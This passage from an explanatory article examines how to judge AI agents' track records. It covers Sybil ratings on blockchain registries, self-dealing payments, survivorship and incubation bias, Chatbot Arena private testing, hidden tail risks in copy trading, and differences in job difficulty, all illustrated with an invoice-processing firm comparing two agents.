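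The evidence is weakest for groundedness. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent anyone a payment of the type that agents commonly use, whether or not it went to the agent they rated. The public record can't confirm the ratings from the other 93.8%, but those ratings aren't necessarily false, because some of these reviewers may have paid in another way or used a free service.

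As for economic soundness, the median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received 70 cents in total, about 259 times the cost of a rating there. This comparison is rough because an operator gains only the extra profit from a better score, and the study didn't measure whether better scores bring customers. But at about a quarter of a cent per rating, almost any gain would make manipulation profitable. The 70-cent median also means that most of these agents do little business.

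### How the researchers traced linked reviewers

Sybil ratings come from several accounts that one party secretly controls. A new blockchain account normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil ratings by finding the account that first sent each reviewer this currency, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They treated reviewers whose funding traced back to the same source as a suspect group, even if the reviewers were active on different blockchains. They then removed all the ratings from these groups to see what remained.

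| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

However, different people may control accounts that were funded from the same source. People who withdraw cryptocurrency from the same exchange may all receive it from one exchange account. Companies that hold wallets for their customers' agents also tend to fund them from a single treasury, and Ling and colleagues point out that this looks the same as one person funding many fake accounts. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but this would not exclude an exchange that sends money from an ordinary account.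 Tracing money back through several funders makes accidental links more likely.

Some groups of reviewers may be honest without being independent. A monitoring company might test thousands of agents from a dozen accounts. Its ratings could all be accurate, but they would still be one company's opinion. Zhang and colleagues describe the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns", which fits this evidence better than calling them all Sybils.

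The method also misses some groups. It cannot link accounts that got their first money from unrelated sources, and it skips accounts funded by smart contracts, including those behind one of the most suspicious patterns in the study. On Base, 80 accounts funded through a single contract each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards.

Even if many of the flags are wrong, the ratings are still poor evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, a group of 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a description file, so nobody could have learned from the registry how to hire them.

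The flagged ratings did not always raise the agents' scores. Xiong and colleagues compared scores before and after removing these ratings, for agents that still had others. The flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, but had lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, the aim may have been to make agents look busy rather than good. On Ethereum, the inflation was worst, at about 16 points, among agents that declared a service, the ones a customer would be most likely to consider.

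Theory suggests that an open register can't entirely keep out Sybils, which are fake accounts run by one party. According to Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. Prost also cites Cheng and Friedman's proof that no symmetric reputation function is safe from these attacks. Roughly, a symmetric function scores accounts only by the pattern of who rated whom, so someone could reproduce the whole pattern of honest ratings with fake accounts, and the copies would score as well as the originals.

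Some functions that start from accounts the user already trusts can avoid this result. The designers of ERC-8004 intended something similar. In the later draft on Ethereum's site, they warn that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks and say they expect other developers to build reputation systems for the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues report that no such system exists yet, so a user has to decide alone which of several thousand unknown accounts to believe.

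### What a payment adds

Singh recommends relying on ratings that come with a payment receipt. Agents often pay through x402. An agent requests something from a website, receives a price, and signs a payment in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. An intermediary then records the payment on the blockchain and covers the fee.

Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They call 21.2% of them fictitious because the payer and the recipient were the same account or the money went round a closed loop of linked accounts. Another 63.8% stayed inside a group of accounts with apparent links, such as an unusual shared source of funds. Only 15% went to an account outside the payer's group, and the researchers may have missed links among those. The intermediaries paid the fees for all the payments, which came to about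 $356,000, or about a quarter of a cent each.

Payments within a group are not necessarily fraudulent, since a company that holds wallets for many customers may have ordinary reasons to move money between them. But neither these payments nor the ratings that cite them are evidence of demand from independent customers.

The few ERC-8004 ratings with receipts have the same weakness. On Base, 770 ratings included a claimed proof of payment, and 92.6% of these came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the registry not verifying the proofs, which lets reviewers make them up. Their payment data suggest another explanation. In 669 cases the proof contained a code that matches a real transfer, and all but one of those transfers went to a single escrow account, which holds customers' money for many agents until a job is done.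 So the money apparently did move, but the transfers don't show which agent each payment was for, or whether the payer and the agent belonged to the same party.

A payment doesn't show that the buyer got anything useful. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), AI agents with wallets bought data from simulated sellers. When a seller asked them to pay again for data they already had, they paid in 52 of 108 encounters. Someone who saw only the payment records might have mistaken these second payments for repeat business.

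Payments make false ratings more expensive only when the operator can't get all the money back. If a marketplace keeps 10% of a $20 job, an operator who secretly hires its own agent loses $2 each time, more than 700 times the cost of a rating on Base. With x402, where an intermediary covers the fee, the operator may lose nothing. A receipt from a marketplace that charges commission is therefore better evidence that a rating is genuine than a receipt for a free transfer.

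### Cleaning up agent A's record

Suppose A and B both make the firm's final eight, and the marketplace, which charges commission, shows whether each rating comes from a paid job. The firm finds no sign of a paid job for 20 of A's 60 ratings, and all 20 are successes. Without those 20, A has 39 successes in 40 ratings. All of B's ratings come from paid jobs, so B still has 372 successes in 400.

A's success rate falls only from 98.3% to 97.5%, but it now rests on a third fewer ratings. The 20 excluded ratings may still be genuine, because some customers use free trials or pay outside the marketplace. The firm does not need to find out whether they are, provided it applies the same rule to every agent, and to failures as well as successes. A now has fewer than the 50 rated jobs the firm required for its shortlist. But the firm applied that minimum to every agent's unchecked ratings, so dropping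 A now would penalise it for a check that the agents it beat never faced.

The remaining 40 ratings could still come from paying accounts that A's operator controls. The firm should ask the operator for a list of the customers who left them and choose which three to call, because the operator would choose the happiest ones. It should also ask those customers when they used A, so that it can give less weight to jobs done before A's model last changed.

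## Looking for the failures that the record leaves out

Even if all 40 of agent A's remaining ratings are honest and come from paying customers, its 97.5% could still mislead the invoice firm. In a large enough market, some ordinary agents will have excellent records by luck, and buyers are most likely to notice those agents.

Suppose that all 200 agents on the marketplace are equally good, with an 88% chance of success on each job, and that each has 40 rated jobs. The chance that an agent succeeds at all 40 is 0.88⁴⁰, or 0.006, and the chance of exactly 39 successes is 40 × 0.88³⁹ × 0.12, or 0.033. The total is 0.039, so about eight of the 200 would match or beat A's record by chance.

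Agent A may be very good, since real agents differ and a very good one is more likely to reach 39 successes than an 88% one, but the record alone can't rule out luck. Agent B's record is much harder to explain by luck, because an 88% agent would reach 372 successes in 400 jobs only about 0.07% of the time. Even if 200 such agents had each done 400 jobs, there would be only a 13% chance that any of them would have a record like B's.

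The firm can do these sums only if it knows how many agents tried. If 200 tried and the marketplace shows only five, the best of the five looks far more impressive than it should.

### The best of several equal agents

For agents that are equally good, a simple formula gives the success rate to expect from whichever one happens to do best:

expected best ≈ p + e × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true success rate and n is the number of jobs per agent. The square root measures how far luck typically moves a score, which is 5.1 percentage points after 40 jobs and 1.6 after 400. The multiplier e depends on the number of agents and is 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for 20 and 2.75 for 200.

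The formula assumes a bell curve, which is inaccurate near 100%. It would give the best of 200 agents a success rate of 102% after 40 jobs. The table therefore uses exact probabilities for 40 jobs and a skew-adjusted bell curve for 400 jobs. Every agent in the table has a true success rate of 88%.

| Number of agents | Best score after 40 jobs each | Best score after 400 jobs each |
|---|---|---|
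| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 91% | 89% |
| 5 | 94% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 20 | 96% | 91% |
| 200 | 99% | 92% |

An operator doesn't need hundreds of agents to produce a flattering record, because most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. Five agents are enough if the records are short, but luck has much less effect on longer records.

### Agents that vanish from the list

Survivorship bias is the error of judging from the records that remain after failures have disappeared. Suppose the marketplace started with 250 agents, each with an 88% chance of success on any job, and removed every agent that had fewer than 34 successes in its first 40 jobs. About 50 agents would be removed. The other 200 would have an average success rate of 90%, which a newcomer would assume was normal.

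Two points is a small error, and removing bad agents usually helps buyers when agents really differ in quality. The bias does more harm when someone uses the list to check whether good records last. If the firm looks up how today's 200 agents scored a year ago, it will miss any that scored well then but have since done badly and been removed, so good records will seem to last longer than they do.

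The cases that disappear from a track record are rarely a random sample. Evans (2009), in *Does Alpha Really Matter?*, found that mutual fund companies were more likely to close established funds with low total returns, but that risk-adjusted returns did not affect the decision. The remaining funds may therefore include some that took large risks and were lucky.

Hygentra's published results for its four trading agents show how much leaving out one agent can raise an average. The company included its losing agent, which lost an average of 0.043% per trade. The average gain across all trades was 0.050%, but without that agent it would have been 0.175%, three and a half times as high. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* also states that Hygentra retired no agents between February and August 2026. That is the right thing to disclose, but it doesn't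 cover agents that the company may have tried and dropped before February.

### Mutual funds with a private past

An operator can also launch several agents and advertise only the one that performs best. Mutual fund companies have long used a similar practice, called incubation. A company starts several funds privately, usually with its own money, and after a few years opens some of them to the public. It then includes their private results in the advertised track record.

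Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk and attracted more money when they opened to the public, but the advantage disappeared after they opened. According to *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, an article from the Darden School of Business at Evans's university, the study covered 1996 to 2005, when companies incubated almost a quarter of new funds. In one case, a company incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its results as a public fund were mediocre.

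Luck is probably not the only reason for the decline. A private fund is easier to run because it doesn't have to handle investors' money flowing in and out. *Star Creation*, a law article on incubation, adds that some companies subsidise their private funds and end the subsidy once the public can buy them. The operator of an invoice agent could do the same by having staff correct the agent's mistakes during its first 40 jobs.

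Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found a similar average advantage, up to 3.41% a year, but many of the released funds had done worse than their peers during incubation. These tended to be lower-risk funds or funds of a type that attracts a lot of money. The calculation for the best of several equal agents therefore describes an extreme case, and sellers may have reasons other than past performance to launch a product.

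Evans also tested ways to remove the bias from fund data. Leaving out small funds didn't work, but leaving out a fund's early years did, as did leaving out results from before the fund had a ticker, the code investors use to find and buy it. The equivalent for an AI agent is to ignore all results from before its public launch.

### Copy traders with several portfolios

Incubating a fund takes years, but a copy trader can do much the same in days. *Stranger Danger?* (Kawai, Soska and colleagues, 2024) uses data collected from two crypto copy-trading platforms, TraderWagon and Bybit, between October 2022 and August 2023. On TraderWagon, a leader could publish up to six portfolios at once, each scored and ranked separately. Leaders could close a losing portfolio at any time and open a new one. Half of all portfolios lasted 2.9 days or less.

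One leader's fourth portfolio did well enough to reach TraderWagon's front page in February 2023, but most of the leader's later portfolios closed quickly at a loss. A follower who looked only at the successful portfolio would have had no reason to expect those losses.

A leader can even guarantee a winner by betting on every outcome. Say a leader opens four portfolios with $100 each and borrows enough that a 5% price move changes a portfolio's value by 50%. Over two such moves, the first portfolio bets that the price will rise twice, the second that it will rise then fall, the third that it will fall then rise, and the fourth that it will fall twice. Whichever way the price moves, one portfolio is right both times and gains 125%, two lose 25%, and one loses 75%. The leader still has $400 in total, minus fees, but now owns a portfolio that has more than doubled.

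Kawai and colleagues describe betting both ways as a rational strategy for TraderWagon's leaders, but they don't measure how many used it. The incentive was strong. Leaders with a portfolio on the first page of the leaderboard made between half and three quarters of their total profit from their share of followers' gains. Each attempt could use little money because the ranking was based on percentage returns, so turning $1 into $2 counted as a 100% return.

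Bybit originally allowed one portfolio per leader. In April 2023 it introduced subaccounts, which let leaders publish more than one, but its website did not directly show which portfolios belonged to the same person. Bybit's rules forbid using several portfolios to take opposing positions, but Kawai and colleagues could not tell how strictly the company enforces them.

They also followed portfolios after Bybit promoted them to Gold, its highest level. Followers' profits, measured over the previous seven days, stayed positive for about a week after the promotion and then plunged. The first week's figures included some profit from before the promotion, so the good run may have ended around the time Bybit promoted the portfolios, much as incubated funds lost their advantage once they opened. For the worst quarter of these portfolios, followers' combined losses exceeded $15,000 within ten days.

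### Private tests before an AI model's launch

AI developers can choose among versions of a model before the public sees any of them. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a site where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model, and a model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of the votes between them.

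*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta had 27 unreleased models on the site in March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten between January and March. Developers saw the private scores and did not have to publish them. A later version of the paper adds that the provider with 27 private versions then made one model public, which ranked second.

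To measure the benefit, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers entered all of these models through Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

They also simulated a developer that tests many versions and keeps the best. The paper gives two incompatible results, with a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the spread determines the result. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes arrived. Arena also pointed out that the two identical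 copies had overlapping margins of error.

The overlap doesn't refute the concern, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores is exploiting random error. The margins suggest how large the effect could be. Each copy's score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10, so the highest score among 27 equally good versions would be about 20 points too high. Those 20 points would bring only about three extra votes in every hundred. They could still move a model several places up the ranking, since four models ranked between the identical copies, which were 17 points apart.

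If the versions really differ, testing them also helps the developer find a better model, as Arena says. The better score is deserved, provided the public gets the same version. It may still be weak evidence of how well the model does other kinds of work, because the developer chose the version that Arena's voters like best. Private testing also gives developers more of the voters' questions to train on. In the researchers' experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard, with limited benefits elsewhere. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

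Arena has since changed its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated in April, still allows developers to test several private versions and see the results privately. But Arena marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived after its release. A developer that offers a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if it turns out to be different. Developers can't stop the testing of a public model once it has begun.

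*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that, without notice, Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to voters, compared with 47 that it had officially retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Arena's rules don't require developers to publish how many versions they tested, so readers still can't correct for the number of attempts.

### Choosing which test to publish

*GardenBench* (2026) observes that AI companies can publish the benchmarks on which a model does well and omit the rest. A developer can do this even with only one model. A developer with several versions can also choose which one to use for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The published scores may therefore have suggested a combination of strengths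 that no single model had.

It is less clear how much this distorts comparisons across the industry. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores and once from benchmarks on which they had not. If developers were training for the first group or reporting scores selectively, their models should look better on it. The difference was not statistically significant. However, a benchmark counted in the first group if even one leading developer had ever reported a score on it, so the comparison could miss selective reporting by a single company.

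### Finding the missing results

The invoice firm's most direct remedy is to ask the operator for every name under which it has offered an invoice agent, every version that has handled customers' jobs, and the results of each, including those it has closed. The firm should also ask about private trials. How it should use the answers depends on whether the agents were really different.

Suppose A's operator had run the same software under five names, and the other four had 34, 35, 34 and 36 successes in 40 jobs. The software's record would then be 178 in 200, or 89%, and A's 97.5% would be the best of its five sets of 40 jobs. If the five agents ran on different software, the other four records would be weaker evidence about A. The firm should still treat A as the best of five attempts, because the chance that at least one of five agents with an 88% success rate reaches 39 successes is 18%,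 compared with 3.9% for a single agent.

The operator may lie or forget, so the firm should put the answer in the contract, where a false statement has consequences. The firm can also compare the answer with company names on old listings. Neither step will uncover a trial that the operator ran only on its own computers. In the example, both operators state in writing that they have had no other invoice agents, so the records stay at 39 successes in 40 for A and 372 in 400 for B.

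The firm can also avoid survivorship bias by listing the agents that were on the marketplace at a past date and following all of them forward, as *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* does with traders on Hyperliquid. To do this, it needs an old copy of the marketplace's listings, perhaps from a web archive. With that copy, the firm can also detect a recent decline that an agent's overall score hides. If an agent had 150 successes in 160 jobs (94%) six months ago and has 270 in 300 (90%) today, it has succeeded in 120 of the 140 jobs since, or 86%.

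The calculation has to include the agents that have disappeared. Suppose 14 of the 20 top-ranked agents from six months ago are still listed and have averaged 92% since. If the six missing agents averaged 80% before they closed, the average for all 20 is 88.4%. The firm won't know the missing agents' true average, but it can try several figures and see whether its conclusion changes. This method still misses agents that failed before the old list was made, and results from six months ago may involve models that the operators have since replaced.

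When neither the operator nor an archive can supply the missing results, the firm can still correct for the number of attempts. It multiplies the chance that one ordinary agent would do this well by the number of agents that tried. For A, 0.039 × 200 gives 7.8 ordinary agents expected to do at least as well by luck. For B, 0.0007 × 200 gives 0.14. The marketplace's count of 200 excludes closed agents and private trials, which makes the correction too small. Counting many near-identical versions as separate attempts makes it too large, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same jobs. Estimating how good A is requires a separate method, shrinkage, which pulls its score towards the average of comparable agents.

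New results avoid most of these problems, because luck in A's old jobs won't help it with new ones. Arena relies on this when it waits for votes cast after a model's release, and the firm can do the same by testing each of the eight finalists on 100 of the firm's past invoices. An agent that succeeds 88% of the time would get 97 or more right in only about one in 700 trials. Even if all eight finalists were agents like this, the chance that at least one would score that high is about 1%.

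## Examining the risks and the jobs behind the results

An honest, complete track record can still overstate how good an agent is. Results depend on skill, but also on the risks the agent takes and the jobs it accepts, and the agent or its operator has a lot of control over both. A trader can make steady small gains by accepting a small chance of a huge loss, and an invoice agent can succeed consistently by taking only easy invoices.

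### A losing strategy with a spotless record

Suppose a leader in copy trading has a strategy that gains 2% in a month with probability 0.97 and otherwise loses 70%. The average monthly result is 0.97 × 2% − 0.03 × 70%, or −0.16%, so followers can expect to lose about 1.9% a year. But the chance of 12 good months in a row is 0.97¹², or 69%, and 12 gains of 2% compound to 27%. If 100 leaders used this strategy independently, about 69 would end the year up 27% with no losing months. Most of the others would be down about 63%.

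A trader needs no skill to close about 97% of positions at a profit. Suppose prices are as likely to rise as to fall, and the trader closes each position once the account is either up 2% or down 70%. A fair bet averages zero, so the gain must come first 70 times out of 72, or 97.2% of the time. Trading costs might lower that to 97%. The trader may sincerely believe in the strategy, because nearly every position ends in profit.

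This also pays the leader well. If followers have committed $1 million and the leader takes 10% of each year's profit, the leader earns about $26,800 in a year without a crash and nothing in a year with one. On average, the leader earns $18,600 a year, while the followers together lose $19,000 a year before paying the leader's share.

A track record has to be very long to rule out rare crashes. This strategy loses money if its monthly chance of a crash is above 2.8%. Even a strategy with a 22% monthly chance would get through a year unharmed 5% of the time, so a spotless year is strong evidence only against risks larger than 22%. Ruling out a monthly risk above 2.8% with the same confidence would take 107 spotless months, or almost nine years. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) calculates that estimating a 5% annual chance of disaster to within two percentage points either way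 would take 475 years of data.

The 107-month figure assumes that a crash wipes out 70% of the money. Foster, Stine and Young (2011) propose a test that works without knowing the size of the hidden loss. It uses Markov's inequality, which implies that a non-negative quantity with an average of 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. If a trader without skill and the benchmark both start with $1, the trader's balance divided by the benchmark's will on average be only 1. In the test's simplest form, the trader's balance therefore has to reach 20 times the benchmark's before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. At 2% a month above the benchmark, that takes 152 months. Few leaders or AI agents will have a record that long under one strategy, so a follower has to look at the positions as well as the returns.

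### Why fees cannot screen out imitators

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) show why it is so hard to solve the problem with a fee contract that makes the strategy unprofitable for the leader. They invent a manager called Oz, who starts a hedge fund with $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by 10 percentage points a year. Oz sells options that each pay the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens during the year, such as an unusually large rise in share prices. A fair price for each option is $100,000. Oz sells 111 of them and puts all the fund's money, now about $111 million, into government bonds that pay 4%.

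There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen and the fund grows to about $115.5 million. If it happens, Oz pays out $111 million and the investors keep only the interest, about $4.5 million. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any gains above the benchmark. Over five years, these fees bring in more than $19 million on average, and there is a 59% chance that the fund never crashes and nobody finds out.

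The same method can imitate almost any record. To turn $1 into $1.03 relative to a benchmark, the manager needs a bet that succeeds with probability 1/1.03 and otherwise loses everything. Such a bet is worth exactly what it costs, so the manager can make it without any skill. Repeating it for ten years succeeds with probability 1/1.03¹⁰, or 74%. Foster and Young give the chance of avoiding a crash for several levels of imitated skill:

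| Yearly return above the benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

An imitator of the 3% manager therefore has a 74% chance of collecting the same fees, so the imitator's expected earnings are at least 74% of the skilled manager's. Postponing all fees until the tenth year doesn't change this chance. Requiring both managers to invest in their own funds doesn't help much either, because the imitator's expected wealth is still 74% of the skilled manager's.

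Penalties that deter imitators can also deter skilled managers. Suppose each manager must deposit $1 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes. The imitator has a 26% chance of losing the deposit, so the scheme isn't worthwhile if the fee is below $344,000. But a skilled manager could gain the same $344,000 over ten years by keeping the $1 million and investing it at 3% above the benchmark, so a fee too low for the imitator is also too low for the skilled manager.

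This argument assumes that the imitator cares only about the average outcome. Many people would not risk $1 million of their own on such a bet, so a deposit could deter them. The argument also assumes that a skilled manager has a better use for the money. Being good at reading invoices doesn't help the operator of an invoice agent earn more on that money, so a deposit may work better for invoice agents than for hedge funds.

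*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) extends the result to clawbacks, which take back earlier bonuses after a loss. No pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using only their past returns, but the paper does not rule out schemes that also require managers to disclose their positions and strategies. Many copy trading platforms show a leader's open trades, so followers can check how much the leader has borrowed and work out what a large price move would do. A leader with $10,000 who holds $70,000 of a currency would lose 70% of the account if that currency fell by 10%.

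### A score that is hard to manipulate

Platforms often adjust returns for risk with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. It fails for the leader with 12 gains of 2%, because returns that never vary have a standard deviation of zero, which makes the ratio infinite. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes other ways to raise the ratio. A manager who gets lucky early in the year can move everything into safe assets, and one who holds assets without a clear market price can spread a loss over several months.

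Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, worked out what a score must look like for such tricks not to pay. It has to rise with returns and penalise risk. It must also add up over time in such a way that a manager gains nothing by changing strategy in response to earlier results. Finally, it has to fit standard theory about how markets price risk. Together, these conditions lead to the following formula:

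Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln( (1/T) × Σ [(1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ)]^(1 − ρ) )

Here rₜ and fₜ are the return and the safe return in period t, T is the number of periods, and Δt is the length of each in years. ρ sets how heavily the score penalises risk. When ρ is above 1, the power 1 − ρ is negative, so a large loss produces a very large term in the sum and the score falls sharply. The score is a yearly rate, and an investor with risk aversion ρ would be equally happy with a safe account paying that much above the normal safe rate.

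The table applies the formula to monthly returns, with ρ = 3 and a safe return of zero.

| Record | Return over the year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The risky leader, 12 good months | 27% | 24% |
| The risky leader, 11 good months and one crash | −63% | −355% |
| A cautious leader, 0.5% every month | 6% | 6% |

The score is a continuously compounded rate, so it can fall below −100%. A score of −355% is equivalent to a safe account losing 97% of its value in a year. But the measure can't penalise a loss that hasn't happened yet, so in the 69% of years without a crash, the risky leader scores four times as high as the cautious one. The measure is manipulation-proof only in the sense that someone without special information can't expect to raise the score by departing from the benchmark.

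It also depends on a suitable ρ. Rácz explains that ρ should make the benchmark a good choice for someone with no special information, and that Goetzmann and colleagues used values from 2 to 4. According to Maillard's *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (2017), the fund-rating company Morningstar uses a very similar measure with a value of 3. Maillard also calculated how strongly the score penalises returns in which large losses are more common than large gains. With ρ = 3 and monthly volatility of 6%, about that of a diversified share portfolio, one unit of negative skewness (a standard measure of this imbalance) raises the penalty for risk by only about 3%. The penalty is about half a percentage point a month, so the increase is tiny, but it grows quickly for more volatile strategies.

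A related calculation makes use of the suspicious smoothness of the risky leader's record. The doubt ratio, which Rácz attributes to Brown and colleagues, compares the scores at ρ = 2 and ρ = 3:

doubt ratio = Θ(2)/(Θ(2) − Θ(3)) + 2

For most funds, the score falls noticeably when ρ rises. If it hardly falls, the fund appears to earn good returns with almost no risk, and the ratio becomes very large. For 12 identical gains of 2%, the two scores are equal, so the ratio is infinite. Brown and colleagues found 34 hedge funds with ratios above 150, about 2% of their sample, and other statistical tests also flagged about 80% of these. A high ratio doesn't prove manipulation, because an honest fund that earned 0.8% a month above the safe rate with a standard deviation of 1% would have a ratio of about 161. A follower who sees such a high ratio should find out what the leader holds before committing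 money.

### How rank and followers change a trader's behaviour

Leaders have reasons to take hidden risks, but that doesn't show how many do. Oehler and Schneider (2022), in *Social trading*, looked for a related kind of gambling on wikifolio, a platform where most of the assets offered were issued in Germany. Traders run virtual portfolios, and followers can invest in certificates that track these portfolios. A private trader can run up to eight portfolios at once and close any of them at any time. The trader sets a performance fee of 5% to 30% and receives up to half of it, but only when a portfolio reaches a new high for the year. A trader who has put no money into the certificates loses nothing when the portfolio falls.

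The data cover 24,101 portfolios with at least six months of history, between December 2011 and February 2019. Oehler and Schneider classed a stock as lottery-like if it had a low price, large price swings that the wider market didn't explain, and a tendency to make occasional big jumps. They then ranked the portfolios by recent returns. Traders near the top and bottom of the ranking made a larger share of their trades in lottery-like stocks than traders in the middle did. Traders near the bottom also bought more of these stocks than they sold, which increased their followers' exposure to them.

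Some of this may reflect long-standing habits rather than a reaction to rank. A portfolio that always holds lottery-like stocks will have extreme returns and often land at one end of the ranking. The pattern remained when the researchers added fixed effects, a standard control for constant differences. But with so many portfolios, even a small shift can be statistically significant, so the result is better evidence that rank has an effect than that the effect is large. The sample also leaves out traders who had closed all their portfolios, many of whom had probably done badly.

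On wikifolio, traders who had invested enough in their own portfolios to earn a "Real Money" label made a larger share of their trades in lottery-like stocks than traders without the label. The stake itself may not have caused the difference, since confident traders may be more willing both to gamble and to invest in themselves. Even so, the label isn't a good reason for followers to expect a trader with money at stake to gamble less.

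A platform that ranks traders by return encourages risks like those of lottery-like stocks, which offer a small chance of a large gain, because a trader who is far behind needs a big win to climb the ranking. Traders who want to look reliable benefit more from steady gains, so a platform that rewards smoothness encourages strategies like the one with the spotless record, which has a small chance of a large loss.

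Traders can also make their records look better by choosing when to take their losses. Investors tend to sell winning positions too early and hold losing ones too long, a pattern economists call the disposition effect. Suppose a leader opens ten positions of $1,000 each. Eight rise by 5%, and the leader closes them. Two fall by 30%, and the leader keeps them open. The closed trades show a 100% success rate and an average gain of 5%, but the ten positions together have lost $200. A platform that averages only closed trades, as eToro did in 2013, would display the 5% gain.

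Having followers seems to affect this habit, known as the disposition effect. Glaser and Risius found in *Effects of transparency* that it varied with the attention traders received from followers who had invested money. Oehler and Schneider found that it grew as followers entrusted more capital to a trader, and Pelster and Hofmann found that it grew with the number of people copying. Gemayel and Preda, however, found a weaker effect among traders on a social platform than among those in a traditional setting. These findings may be compatible, since trading in public could make people more disciplined overall while a large following makes it harder to admit a loss. A follower can avoid most of the problem by judging a leader on the change in total account value, including open positions and excluding deposits and withdrawals.

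### Rare disasters in ordinary work

Invoice agents can also carry hidden risks. Suppose one invoice in 2,000 comes from a criminal posing as a supplier and giving new bank details, and paying it costs the firm $40,000. An agent that never checks bank details saves a little time on every job but costs the firm an average of $20 per invoice, far more than its maximum fee of 40 cents. Yet it has an 82% chance of completing 400 jobs without encountering such a fraud, so we can learn almost nothing from Agent B's 372 successes about how it would handle one.

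The firm can test whether an agent catches fraud before a real case occurs by adding ten fake invoices with changed bank details to its trial, on a test system that can't send money. An agent that catches only 80% of such frauds would have an 11% chance of catching all ten. The firm should score these cases separately from ordinary invoices, because a combined score could look high even if the agent missed a few expensive frauds.

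### Easy jobs and hard jobs

A rating of "success" counts the same for a clean one-page invoice as for a handwritten one in a foreign currency. The firm therefore asks both operators to describe each job behind their ratings. A colleague who hasn't seen the results labels a job hard if the invoice is handwritten, uses a foreign currency or covers more than one order, and easy otherwise. Someone who knew the results might be tempted to label a job hard just because an agent failed it.

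| | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 38 of 38 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) |
| Agent B | 291 of 300 (97%) | 81 of 100 (81%) | 372 of 400 (93%) |

Only 5% of A's jobs were hard, compared with 25% of B's. With A's mix of jobs, B's success rate would have been 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 81%, or 96.2%. So A's easier work explains about 3 of the 4.5 percentage points between the two agents' success rates.

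Half of the firm's own invoices are hard. For that mix, B's record suggests a success rate of 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 81%, or 89%, with a margin of error of about four points. The same calculation for A gives 75%, but this figure is almost useless because A's record includes only two hard jobs. A 95% confidence interval for A's success rate on hard jobs runs from about 1% to 99%. If A really never fails on easy invoices, it needs to succeed on only 78% of hard ones to match B, and an agent that good would still get exactly one of two right, as A did, about a third of the time. The firm therefore can't conclude that A is worse, but A's 97.5% is very little evidence of how it would handle the hard half of the work.

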